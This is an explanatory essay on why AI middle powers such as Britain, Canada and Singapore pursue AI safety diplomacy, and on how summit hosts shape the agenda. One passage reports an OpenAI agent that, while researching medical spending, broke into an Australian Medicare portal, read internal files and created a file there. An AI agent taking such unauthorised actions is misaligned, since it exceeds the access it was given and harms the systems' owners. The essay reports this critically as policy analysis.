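# Why middle powers pursue AI safety diplomacy, and what they gain and risk

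## Which countries are AI middle powers, and what is safety diplomacy?

AI safety diplomacy is governments' international work to reduce severe risks from artificial intelligence. They hold summits, set up institutions, agree on standards and seek commitments from companies and one another. The risks include AI helping people build biological or chemical weapons, large-scale cyberattacks, and systems that resist human correction or shutdown. Companies in the United States and China, the two leading AI states, develop almost all of the most capable systems. Many of the other countries active in this diplomacy, such as Britain, Canada, Japan, Singapore and Norway, have no independent company at that level. Writers on the subject usually call these countries "AI middle powers", borrowing the term "middle power" from international relations, where scholars have argued over its meaning for decades.

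### Frontier models and where they come from

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the state of the art, as the term is used in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026). General-purpose models can do many kinds of task, such as writing, programming or analysing images, and other firms can build their own products on them.

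Some laws draw a sharper line, based on the amount of computation used to train a model. California's 2025 Senate Bill 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, carries "systemic risk". Both laws use computation as a proxy for ability, which is harder to measure, and neither threshold changes automatically as the most advanced models improve.

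Training on this scale takes enormous numbers of specialised chips, along with data centres and electricity to run them, and few companies can pay for all of this long before any revenue arrives. *Middle power AI agency* (2026), from the Washington think tank Brookings, puts expected capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle at more than $700 billion in 2026, much of it for AI infrastructure. Private investment in AI in 2025 was nearly $286 billion in the United States, compared with a reported $12.4 billion in China, though the Chinese figure omits much of the money that the state directs.

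Computing power is concentrated in the same places as the money. *Geopolitics of AI*, a data collection from the industry research group Epoch AI, estimates from customs records that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, leaving roughly 18% for all other countries. Ownership is just as concentrated. According to Epoch AI, the five American companies named above held 71% of the global total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Some older accounts put the combined share of the United States and China at about 90%, which matches Epoch AI's May 2025 count of three-quarters in the United States and 15% in China. That count covered large chip clusters rather than all chips, so the lower combined share of about 82% in the customs-based estimate does not show that capacity has spread.

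Counts of models show a similar pattern, with a smaller gap between the United States and China. The annual *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), lists 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China and five from South Korea. Canada, France, Hong Kong and Britain had one each. "Notable" is a looser standard than "frontier", since a model can qualify through historical significance or frequent citation. The list also grows as its compilers add older models. Brookings reports that South Korea's science ministry later gave the 2025 totals as 59 for the United States, 35 for China and eight for South Korea. South Korea is therefore the closest to being a third major producer, but it is far behind the other two.

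A single Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures almost every leading AI chip, so one part of the supply chain lies outside both leading states. Models and computing are concentrated in those two states, but other countries also have assets, which is part of why the word "power" in "middle power" is justified.

### Three ways to define a middle power

Canadian officials proposed the term "middle power" in the 1940s, during the negotiations that created the United Nations, when Canada and Australia wanted a recognised role for states that were neither great powers nor negligible. Scholars have since offered a few kinds of definition.

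The most obvious way to identify middle powers is to rank countries by material strength, measured by economic output, population and military spending. Robertson and Carr (2023), in *Is anyone a middle power?*, point out that the results do not match the way people use the label. Canada and Australia, the standard examples, usually rank between eighth and fifteenth on such lists, far above the middle of 195 states. Russia, Brazil and Iran rank close to them but are almost never called middle powers, so the label depends on something other than size.

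In *Relocating Middle Powers* (1993), a study of Australian and Canadian foreign policy, Andrew Cooper, Richard Higgott and Kim Richard Nossal defined a middle power by its behaviour: it looks for multilateral solutions, prefers compromise, and builds coalitions around particular problems. This became the most popular definition and the most criticised. Robertson and Carr examined two decades of policy in six countries that call themselves middle powers (Canada, Australia, South Korea, Indonesia, Turkey and Mexico). They found that the theory no longer helped to distinguish or explain these countries, and recommended that scholars stop using the concept for present-day states. Higgott (2026) concedes that middle powers were never such good international citizens as the model implied. He describes today's middle powers as pragmatic states that hedge between Washington and Beijing issue by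 issue, and considers the southern ones at least as important as the northern originals.

The behavioural definition has a further defect for the study of AI diplomacy. If a middle power is by definition a country that works constructively for the common good, researchers cannot ask whether its summits and institutes serve safety or its own prestige, because the answer is already built into the definition.

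Schwab and colleagues avoid this by classifying countries by their position in the AI economy. They define an AI middle power as a country that hosts no frontier developer but has enough weight as a market, regional rule-maker or participant in international negotiations to affect how companies deploy models and what developers must demonstrate. Without a frontier developer, such a country cannot regulate at the point where a model acquires its abilities. They deliberately exclude wealth as a criterion because Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil and Chile are drafting significant AI rules. The resulting group is very mixed. The study's composite score, which combines economic weight, defence, computing resources, diplomatic reach and other measures, ranges from 3.42 for Kenya to 8.15 for France.

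Politicians use the term more freely than any of these scholars. At Davos in January 2026, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, urged middle powers to act together. *What the Burnham government should do in its foreign policy* (2026), a paper from the London think tank Chatham House, uses the term for any internationally influential country other than the United States or China.

### The difficult cases

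Britain is hard to place because Google DeepMind, which develops frontier models for Google, is based in London. Schwab and colleagues ask whether any developer headquartered in a country has trained a model above the Californian threshold. Read literally, that test might rule Britain out as a middle power, but they still class it as one. DeepMind's ownership supports their choice, since the laboratory belongs to an American company that controls the capital and most of the computing. Stanford HAI also lists DeepMind's work under Google in its tally of organisations. Britain's permanent seat on the UN Security Council makes it a great power on some traditional lists, but its ministers speak of "other middle powers" when they discuss AI.

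Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada train and release general-purpose models, but outside estimates put their computing below 10^26 operations, so Schwab and colleagues describe the two countries as boundary cases. The study might have classified them differently had it used the European threshold, which is ten times lower. For France, at least, dependence on foreign companies is a stronger reason to call it a middle power than the computing threshold. Brookings notes that Mistral relies increasingly on Nvidia for hardware and on Microsoft for finance and customers. Still, unlike Norway's government, the French and Canadian governments have a domestic developer to consider when they negotiate over frontier AI.

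The European Union is a different case because it is not a country. *Middle Powers in Global AI Governance*, a 2026 conference paper, groups it with the United States and China as a major power and reserves the middle rank for states such as Britain and South Korea. *Capability club*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), lists it among the middle powers, alongside Australia, Britain, Canada, India, Japan and South Korea. The EU has the market and legal powers of a major power, but not the computing capacity or the models. Because it builds almost none of the leading models, its position is much like that of the other middle powers, though its ability to set conditions for developers gives it more leverage.

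India easily meets the positional definition of a middle power but fits the behavioural one poorly. It hosted the AI Impact Summit in February 2026, and Reliance Industries plans a one-gigawatt data centre in Gujarat. But its foreign policy is the standard example of hedging. Higgott describes India siding with Washington on security in the Indian Ocean while buying Russian oil and negotiating with Beijing over their shared border.

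The Gulf states have capital and room for data centres, which most middle powers lack. Epoch AI records plans for a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi and up to 500 megawatts for Humain, a Saudi AI company. However, hosting data centres does not necessarily mean that a government controls them or develops the models that run on them. The Emirati company G42 is to build the Abu Dhabi campus and run it with several American firms, and Humain's plan depends on several hundred thousand Nvidia chips.

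None of these countries belongs to a separate camp. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Britain, India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined Japan, South Korea, Australia, Singapore and Israel in signing an American-led declaration on the security of AI supply chains. Two months earlier, the Emirates had also signed a call for international control of frontier models.

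From here on, an AI middle power means a country or bloc outside the leading AI states with enough market, expertise, industry or diplomatic standing to influence how AI is governed. This definition follows the positional approach because that approach makes no assumption about motives. It includes Britain, France, Canada, the EU, India, the Emirates, Germany, Japan, South Korea, Australia and Singapore. Saudi Arabia and Qatar have a weaker case, based mainly on money and sites. The definition counts diplomatic standing so that it includes Norway and Finland, which led the September call. Neither is among the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues mapped, but that sample was chosen partly for regional spread and the researchers' languages.

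### Four kinds of safety diplomacy

The simplest form of safety diplomacy is convening a meeting. The host government chooses the subject and the guests and usually writes the first draft of any agreement, as Britain did when it opened the series of AI summits at Bletchley Park in 2023. A smaller example came on 9 November 2026, when Emmanuel Macron gathered governments and companies for a remote meeting. Seven companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, signed a text supporting independent evaluation (testing by people who do not work for the developer) and better reporting of incidents. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* notes that the French announcement gave no timetable and no penalties, which makes the text a voluntary commitment.

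Other governments supply expertise. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models under agreements with their developers, evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos in April 2026 and showed that it could exploit security weaknesses. Liz Kendall, then the technology secretary, said many countries wanted to learn from the work and promised to publish good practice for evaluators that July, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). Convening and sharing expertise often happen together. At Macron's meeting, Britain offered its institute's help, and Japan's prime minister pointed to the skills of his country's own institute.

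Middle powers build coalitions because they have little influence alone. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* reports that a policy adviser at a 2026 event in Ottawa said nothing would happen if Carney called for a pause in AI development by himself. The clearest recent attempt to speak jointly is the "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", which the leaders of Finland and Norway launched on 21 September 2026. Twenty-two leaders endorsed it at first. They asked developers for mandatory testing before release, and asked UN members to explore an institution that would bring governments together once models cross agreed capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger precautions or consultations. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* reports that the United States, China, Britain and France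 were not on the list.

Economic pressure is the only one of the four that threatens a developer with a loss. In an October 2026 commentary, summarised in PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr proposed that middle powers open their combined markets only to companies that accept testing before release and independent audits. No coalition has moved beyond the proposal stage, but the EU already legally requires model developers to evaluate their models. Schwab and colleagues found no other jurisdiction in their sample that does.

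### Safety diplomacy and national AI capacity

The same governments also want AI of their own, and they often pursue both aims through the same ministers, partners and meetings. Policy papers call this second aim "sovereign AI", which Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) describes as the ability to influence, develop and deploy the technology in line with national interests. Britain's Sovereign AI unit, for example, works like a venture capital firm. Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy (2026) cites the unit's investment in Isomorphic Labs, which uses AI to design drugs. This investment may be good industrial policy, but it does not make frontier models built in California or Hangzhou safer.

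One workable way to distinguish safety diplomacy from capacity-building is to ask what an initiative would change if it succeeded. Safety diplomacy aims to change how developers test, release or restrain dangerous models, whoever owns them, while capacity-building aims to change who owns the models, chips and data centres. The two compete for money. The November supply-chain declaration is mostly capacity-building, although its promise to stop the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology has some bearing on safety. Testing institutes are harder to classify because engineers who can find a model's dangerous abilities are also useful to a country that wants to build or buy models.

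Some advocates of cooperation want middle powers to build AI capacity first. Shortly before the Indian summit, ECFR argued that middle powers should pool research and computing and leave joint regulation for later, because most of them had little interest in governing AI together. That judgement is now partly out of date, because the leaders of Australia, Canada and the European Commission, all on ECFR's list of prospective partners, signed the September call seven months later. The two aims remain linked, however. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) reports that Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, said in London that autumn that he wanted coalitions of like-minded countries both to build the technology and to govern it.

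## Why do middle powers care about AI they do not build?

An unsafe AI model can do damage in any country, but most of the money it earns goes to its developer, the developer's investors and the government that taxes them. A country without a leading developer therefore has reason to want more caution than a country with one. BetaKit reports that Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who oversees the International AI Safety Report, told the 2026 event in Ottawa on middle powers that countries like Canada had a lot to gain from advanced AI but also a lot to lose, whether through unsafe use, malicious use or economic domination.

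### How exposure works

Two governments can agree about a danger and still want different policies. Suppose, using invented numbers, that faster AI development earns 10 for the developer's country and 1 for a country that only uses the products. It also adds a 1% chance of a disaster that would cost each country 300, which is an expected loss of 3 each. The developer's country expects a net gain of 7 (10 − 3) and favours speed, while the other expects a net loss of 2 (1 − 3) and favours caution.

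The two countries disagree only when the added chance of disaster is between about 0.33% and 3.3%. A country gains on balance from faster development as long as that added chance is smaller than the country's gain divided by its possible loss, which is 10/300 for the developer's country and 1/300 for the other. Both favour speed below this range and caution above it. Nobody knows the real probability, so governments may also disagree because they estimate it differently.

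Faster development can still be good for the world even if the second country loses. With only these two countries, the total is 7 − 2 = 5, and the developer's country could pay the other one 2 in compensation and keep 5. But if four countries each lose 2, the total falls to 7 − 8 = −1. The developer's country still expects to gain 7, so it has no selfish reason to slow down.

If cheaper services and more productive firms brought the second country 4 instead of 1, it would expect to come out ahead and would side with the developer. In *The Awareness Gap*, an essay on AI geopolitics, Leicht gives two reasons to expect a small gain. Middle powers cannot tax foreign developers as easily as the United States can, and they cannot count on AI spreading through their economies quickly enough to make up for lost jobs. He warns that such a country might try to hold AI back, for example by restricting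 exports of chip-making machinery from the Dutch company ASML. But it would want slower AI even if there were no risk of disaster, and a share of the profits would resolve its complaint without making any model safer.

Exposure also affects policy only if a government notices it, and Leicht's main complaint is that most middle powers did not. The Biden administration's rules on chip exports sorted countries into three tiers and would have limited what many of them could build, yet the governments concerned did not react publicly in any meaningful way. The Trump administration later withdrew the rules. Leicht considered Britain an exception, and the diplomacy of autumn 2026 suggests that several other governments have since noticed their exposure.

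### The free-rider puzzle

Exposure explains why a government would want safer models, but not why it would pay for them. If testing makes a frontier model less dangerous, every country benefits, including those that contributed nothing. *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966) analysed this problem for military alliances and predicted that the largest members would carry a disproportionate share of the cost while smaller members would free-ride. By that reasoning, Norway and Singapore would leave AI safety to the United States.

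Spending on public testing institutes does not follow this pattern. The American testing body receives about $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth of the budget of Britain's AI Security Institute, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The comparison leaves out spending by companies and other agencies, so it does not show that Britain spends more on AI safety overall. Still, the theory implies that the larger state's institute should have the larger budget.

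Middle powers may care about AI they do not build partly because they cannot rely on the leading state to make it safe. The leading member of a military alliance usually wants the shared protection at least as much as its allies do. In AI, the leading state also gains the most from moving quickly, so it may provide less safety than its size would suggest. President Donald Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails, and a small country cannot free-ride on protection if nobody provides it.

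Suppose that a testing programme would halve the added risk in the first example, from 1% to 0.5%. Each country's expected loss would fall by 0.5% of 300, or 1.5. If the programme costs 4, a country that pays for it alone has a net loss of 2.5 and does better to wait for someone else to act. But if the sponsor also receives benefits worth 3 that other countries do not share, such as early knowledge of new models, investment or influence, it has a net gain of 1.5 + 3 − 4 = 0.5. The programme is then worth running even if nobody else contributes.

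Joint action is another solution. If four countries split the cost, each pays 1 and comes out 0.5 ahead. But each would do better by leaving, as long as the others carried on. The remaining three would pay about 1.33 each and still gain slightly, while the country that left would get the full 1.5 for nothing. An agreement that the programme goes ahead only if all four pay removes this temptation, because a country that leaves gets 0 instead of 0.5. This is one reason coalitions care about firm commitments as well as the number of members.

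Both solutions assume that testing reduces the risk, which requires the developer to act on the results. If the private benefits were worth 5 instead of 3, a government would gain 1 overall even if its programme made no model safer. A country's spending on safety diplomacy therefore does not show that the diplomacy works, or that safety is the reason for it.

Governments usually have several motives at once, and most of them lead to the same action. A prime minister who fears AI and one who wants publicity may both host a summit. Their motives are easier to tell apart when they have to give something up.

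### Security

Security is the reason governments state most openly. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said he supported the September call for control of frontier models because the risks cross borders, so effective safeguards require international cooperation, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, gave a more specific warning to a parliamentary committee on 30 November 2026. He cited a letter from the AI Security Institute about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors without human involvement. The institute wrote that this prospect had come much closer in recent months. Though "highly uncertain", it believed that AI's abilities could grow faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could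 outpace human control, calls for global action*.

A government motivated mainly by security would likely fund protection at home as well as diplomacy, share its findings with other countries, press reluctant companies for incident reports, and keep working after public attention fades.

Britain's recent conduct fits much of this. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Burnham offered the institute's expertise to other countries and asked developers to report incidents quickly. The same announcement lists £500 million from the Budget for frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, on top of £200 million from the previous spending review. It does not break down the £500 million, so the total is a poor guide to how much Britain spends on making frontier models safer. It is too early to know whether the effort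 will last.

### Two incidents in 2026

Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by itself) broke into an Australian government website while researching medical spending. OpenAI was using the agent internally, without the safeguards typical of its public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, by sending instructions through the public interface that the server carried out without requiring an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the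 server.

The breach did little direct harm. The portal held aggregate figures on healthcare use, with no individual claims, bank details or medical histories, and OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had accessed patient records. Deputy prime minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor" (Information Age, *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*). Prime minister Anthony Albanese nevertheless called the breach "obviously unacceptable" and criticised OpenAI's delay in reporting it (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026).

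OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after a review of past agent activity, but did not notify Australia until 10 September, 83 days after the breach. Australia caused some of the later delay. OpenAI sent its message to an inbox for security tips from the public, where staff at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, found it almost 36 hours later. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute.

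The breach shows that a country can be exposed to a model that nobody there has bought. OpenAI was using the agent internally, so Australian rules on which AI products companies may sell would probably not have prevented the breach. Australia's own monitoring also missed it, so the government depended on OpenAI for the facts. That is a practical argument for international incident reporting. But the portal was an old system with a weakness that better maintenance might have removed, so part of the remedy is domestic. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, told Cyprus Mail that governments should first consider enforcing their existing laws against computer intrusion.

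The British case had more serious effects, but its cause is less certain. On the night of Thursday 26 November, the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays pensions and benefits to millions of people, detected an attempt to access its systems without authorisation. The Korea Times' *UK's biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by cyberattack* (2026) reports that the department took a range of services offline as a precaution and confirmed two days later that the incident was a deliberate attack. Regular payments continued. The department's later notice, *Temporary disruption to some DWP online services*, said that the online platform for Universal Credit, a major benefit, was back online and that there was no evidence of customer data loss so far.

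Burnham told the committee that the speed and nature of the activity indicated the attackers had used AI tools. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* reports that the government is treating the attack as AI-enabled. Investigators have not established who was responsible, and the government has not publicly identified the tools. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026) notes that the assessment of AI use is not a completed forensic finding.

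Burnham also said that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. In the centre's more restrained account, reported by IBTimes UK, the attackers exploited familiar weaknesses and gained no abilities that ordinary attackers lacked, but AI made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. This still increases the danger to a country with many poorly protected systems. But without knowing which model the attackers used, no one can say whether limits on frontier AI would have stopped them.

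The two incidents may not have caused the policies around them. Australia was among the first signatories of the September call, which its sponsors issued about two days after Albanese's office learned of the Medicare breach. But Australia already had an AI Safety Institute and had angered technology companies by banning social media for children under 16. Britain had offered its institute's help at Emmanuel Macron's meeting on 9 November, more than two weeks before the attack on the department. Burnham cited that attack to argue for his cyber policies, but this does not show that he would have acted differently without it.

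### Access to models

Governments also want to secure their own use of AI. In January 2026, a British minister told the House of Lords that the £500 million Sovereign AI Unit existed to secure the country's ability to "access, shape and, where necessary, control critical AI capabilities" (Parallel Parliament, *Thursday 22nd January 2026*, 2026). In a Lords debate two weeks earlier, the government had argued that Britain could not enjoy AI's benefits unless the technology was safe and the country kept "real agency" over its development and use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Systems*, 2026).

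A government that mainly wants access should prefer private agreements with developers to public rules, and should avoid threatening the companies whose models it needs. It may also guard a special relationship instead of helping other countries get the same terms. A government mainly concerned with safety would accept worse terms for itself if that led to stronger testing for everyone.

The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from Britain's institute, so access depends partly on the developer's goodwill. Asked about this in parliament, Burnham acknowledged that AI posed national security risks but added that it could also help to keep people safe, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. His cautious answer is compatible with the access motive, but it is weak evidence, since prime ministers have many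 reasons to avoid public quarrels with companies.

The United Arab Emirates is a clearer example of a government seeking access for its own sake. According to Leicht, it used its money and energy supplies to negotiate a chip deal with Washington that the earlier export rules would have prevented. It did not need to present the deal as a safety measure. The Emirates later signed the September call, so a government that wants more chips may also have some interest in limits.

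### Investment

The British government made the economic case for safety at the Bletchley summit in 2023. The UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* quotes Michelle Donelan, then the technology secretary, as saying that the steps agreed at the summit would help humanity gain the better healthcare, higher productivity and new industries she expected "safe and responsible AI" to unlock. A reputation for careful but welcoming regulation could attract companies, so the host of a safety summit may hope for offices and data centres as well as safer models.

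A government that mainly wants investment is likely to invite many companies, announce deals alongside safety commitments and soften any rule that might drive developers away. It is also likely to become less interested in safety when it sees more to gain from rapid adoption. A government motivated by security is likely to become more active on safety as models become more capable, even if it loses some business.

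In 2025, governments' behaviour was closer to the investment prediction. *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance* (Shamir and Khullar, 2025) describes a summit in Canada where leaders largely ignored the governance of frontier models. Their joint statement was about prosperity, and the main initiatives were meant to help governments and small businesses adopt AI. The European Union withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive the same year. Models were still becoming more capable, so a decline in risk cannot explain the change.

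Britain and Canada still agreed at the same summit to a partnership between their testing institutes, so the retreat from safety was only partial. They also signed a memorandum with Cohere, again pursuing safety and industrial aims at the same meeting. Leaders may also have doubted the warnings in 2025 and taken them more seriously in 2026. That would fit a security motive, but only in governments whose view of the danger had changed.

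### Standing

Some governments say openly that they want a more important place in the world. In a speech published in Caithness Business' *Britain must secure greater control and leverage over AI*, Britain's technology secretary argued that a country that wants leverage must become "a keystone in the global tech architecture", an indispensable partner to others. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) less flatteringly describes Britain as unable to compete with the United States or China in computing or number of developers, and so trying to put itself at the centre of the discussion about oversight.

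Standing is useful to a country if it leads other governments and companies to listen to its proposals. A government that seeks standing for its own sake would probably prefer public events to technical work, want its name on agreements, and show little interest in initiatives led by other countries. It would probably also care more about who signs a document than about what the signatories do afterwards.

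British practice offers some support for this. The government wants the G20 to adopt a "Manchester Compact", named after the city that will host the summit in November 2027. King Charles presented his Dumfries House Principles to technology executives at Buckingham Palace on 4 December 2026. They are named after the Scottish house where he had gathered industry figures in September. The principles call on developers and deployers to share responsibility for foreseeable harms, but The National notes that their backers did not design them to shape future regulation. These examples are limited evidence because the King is not the government and diplomats have long named agreements after places. Better evidence would come from a case in which Britain had to sacrifice its own proposal to help another country's stronger one succeed.

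### Domestic opinion

Leaders in Britain and Australia plainly believed that voters were paying attention to AI. Burnham told the committee it was "unbelievable" how quickly AI had grown in importance since he became prime minister in July. He has given Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI safety, a seat at the Cabinet table and created a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. In Australia, Albanese publicly blamed OpenAI for its late notification, while Marles tried to reassure people that the breach had done little damage.

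Repeated surveys measure public concern better than politicians' impressions do, because parliamentary questions and newspaper coverage can grow faster than voters' interest. If public opinion is driving the diplomacy, activity is likely to rise after widely reported incidents and fall when voters turn to other problems. In that case, governments are also likely to favour visible measures, such as reviews, new committees and public criticism of foreign companies, over slow work on testing methods, and to differ according to what their own voters fear, even where their exposure to AI is similar.

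Australia's taskforce and "urgent and immediate review" fit this pattern, but a government concerned only with security would also investigate a breach of its own systems. A better test will come in 2027, when the Australian government plans to introduce AI safety legislation. If the Medicare story is out of the news by then and ministers still support rules that companies dislike, short-term public pressure will be a weaker explanation for their conduct.

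### A habit of relying on international rules

Middle powers can rarely impose terms on larger states, and many have prospered under rules that larger states helped to maintain. In a January 2026 speech, transcribed in the World Economic Forum's *Davos 2026* (2026), Mark Carney said that Canada had benefited from international institutions and that American dominance had helped to provide open sea lanes, a stable financial system and collective security. He admitted that the strongest countries had always exempted themselves from the rules when it suited them. He argued that this arrangement had now broken down because great powers were using trade, finance and supply chains to coerce others.

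Carney proposed joint action, and part of his reasoning resembles the second calculation above. He argued that shared investments in resilience cost less than separate national "fortresses". He said a country that negotiates alone with a dominant power bargains from weakness and competes with its neighbours to be the most accommodating. On AI, he said only that Canada was cooperating with like-minded democracies so that they would not have to choose between "hegemons and hyper-scalers" (hyper-scalers are the companies that run the largest data centres). His argument was about dependence, and the speech did not discuss dangerous models.

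If the habit of relying on rules explains AI diplomacy, we would expect a country to work through existing institutions, seek wide membership and accept limits on itself. We would also expect it to apply the same standards to allies and rivals, as Carney urged, and to behave similarly on trade or territorial disputes. The September call fits well, since its sponsors wanted UN members to build on existing international mechanisms. At Davos, Carney described Canada's approach as "value-based realism", a phrase he borrowed from Alexander Stubb, the Finnish president who helped to launch the call.

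Canada is a less certain case. Carney told middle powers to build new coalitions, issue by issue, instead of waiting for the old order to return. Five months later, a policy adviser at the Ottawa event complained that the speech had produced little meaningful follow-up. That same week, at the G7 summit in France, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for an American-led coalition on AI risks, according to BetaKit, and Carney reportedly agreed that the United States could lead one. Canada still signed the September call, although the United States did not.

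## How does hosting a summit shape the agenda?

Hosting a summit is a comparatively cheap kind of safety diplomacy. Switzerland expects to spend about 6 million francs on the next global AI summit, in Geneva in June 2027, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit*. Britain spends many times that on its testing institute every year. The host gains considerable influence over what governments and companies discuss, but it cannot make them sign anything.

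### What a host controls

States let one of their number run large negotiations because such negotiations tend to fail in predictable ways. Tallberg (2006), in *Formal Leadership in Multilateral Negotiations*, describes three of these problems. Too many parties raise too many issues, and the agenda becomes overcrowded or never settles. Governments hide what they would accept, because admitting it weakens their bargaining position, so they can miss a deal that would suit everyone. A group of states also needs someone to deal with outsiders on its behalf. A chair can solve all three problems, but it can also use the advantages of the position for its own benefit.

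One advantage of hosting an AI summit is control over procedure, which begins long before the meeting. The host picks the title and draws up the guest list. It can commission studies so that everyone starts from the same account of the problem, and circulate a draft declaration so that other governments amend its text instead of comparing rival drafts. At the meeting, it decides which questions get a session, who speaks, and which discussions are private. Afterwards, it publishes a summary of what people said and has a say in who hosts next.

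The other advantage is information. Governments tell the chair in confidence what they cannot accept, so the chair knows better than anyone else where their positions overlap. Tallberg expects chairs to use this knowledge first to find an agreement and then to steer the group towards the version the chairs themselves prefer.

When every guest must agree to a declaration, the host can shape it only within the range that the most reluctant guest will accept. Suppose that declarations on AI are ranked from 0 (no demands on developers) to 10 (very strict demands), and that three guests would sign anything up to 9, 6 and 3 respectively. The text can then be no stricter than 3. A host that wants strict rules will propose a 3, while a host that wants few rules may propose a 1, and all three guests will sign either.

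Tallberg makes the same point about consensus rules, which leave a chair far less room than majority voting does. AI summits differ from the negotiations he describes because a government can decline to sign without blocking the others. The host in the example could therefore publish a 6 and lose one signature. Whether that is worthwhile depends on which country refuses, because if it is the one that builds the models, the stricter text covers only countries with little AI development to restrain.

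Some evidence suggests that a host's management of a summit affects its results. *The 'power of process'* compares the UN climate talks in Copenhagen, which broke down in 2009, with those in Cancún, which reached agreement a year later. The participants' interests and relative power had hardly changed, and the study attributes much of the difference to how the host government and the UN ran the talks. However, a single pair of conferences is limited evidence, and having seen the Copenhagen talks fail may also have made governments more willing to agree in Cancún.

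Companies, researchers and campaigners also attend AI summits. But Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, finds that states still make the decisive choices about the agenda, the negotiations and how to carry out the results.

The AI summits have moved to a new host each time. Tallberg predicts that states will tolerate some self-interest from a rotating chair, since each expects a turn and no chair stays for long. He says the main weakness of rotation is that a new chair may not continue the last one's work.

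### Bletchley Park, November 2023

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, had both commercial and diplomatic aims. In his *PM London Tech Week speech* (June 2023), he said that Britain should remain one of the world's technology capitals and become the best country in which to start and grow a technology business. LBC's *Rishi Sunak warns AI safety should be world priority* reports that, shortly before the summit, he sought other governments' support for a first international statement on the nature of AI risks and a global expert panel inspired by cooperation on climate change. He also promised not to "rush to regulate".

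Before delegates met at the 2023 AI Safety Summit, Britain had published its own description of the problem, and companies had published their answers to it. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) lists five objectives that the government had published on 4 September, four of them about the risks of frontier AI or ways to make it safer. On 25 October the government released a discussion paper on what frontier models could do and what dangers they posed. Two days later it published a guide to safety practices, and seven companies, including Amazon, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, published their own safety policies.

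Control over the subject did not guarantee attendance. A week before the summit, the Institute for Government (2023), a London think tank, wrote that critics disliked the narrow guest list and the attention to hypothetical disasters. Kamala Harris, the American vice-president, had only just confirmed that she would come, and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, had not yet confirmed. About 150 people took part.

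Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) on 1 November, the summit's opening day. It warns that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberately or by accident. It expresses particular concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and gives the developers of frontier models a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety.

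But the governments promised little that would constrain anyone. They agreed to identify shared risks, build scientific evidence and develop their own policies. They accepted that these policies might differ according to national circumstances, and endorsed a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation. Natorski treats the text as typical of international documents on AI, which usually set great opportunities beside great risks. Britain got the statement it wanted, and so many countries could agree to it largely because it required little of them.

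Because of the order of business, Britain could ask for more on the second day. A smaller group of governments and companies then agreed that states would develop their own ways to evaluate models, and that companies would support independent testing of their next models. All the countries present also welcomed a scientific report that Britain had commissioned, led by Yoshua Bengio. This was the closest result to the expert panel Sunak had proposed.

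Britain also used the chair's summary to record ideas that participants had not agreed on. Some had suggested that developers should have to prove a model safe before releasing it, perhaps once it crossed a capability threshold. Others wanted governments to test models early in training, or thought voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal basis. No delegation has to sign a chair's summary, so a host can use one to preserve a proposal for later meetings. The British summary also included some priorities for "the UK itself, beyond its role as Chair".

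### Inviting China

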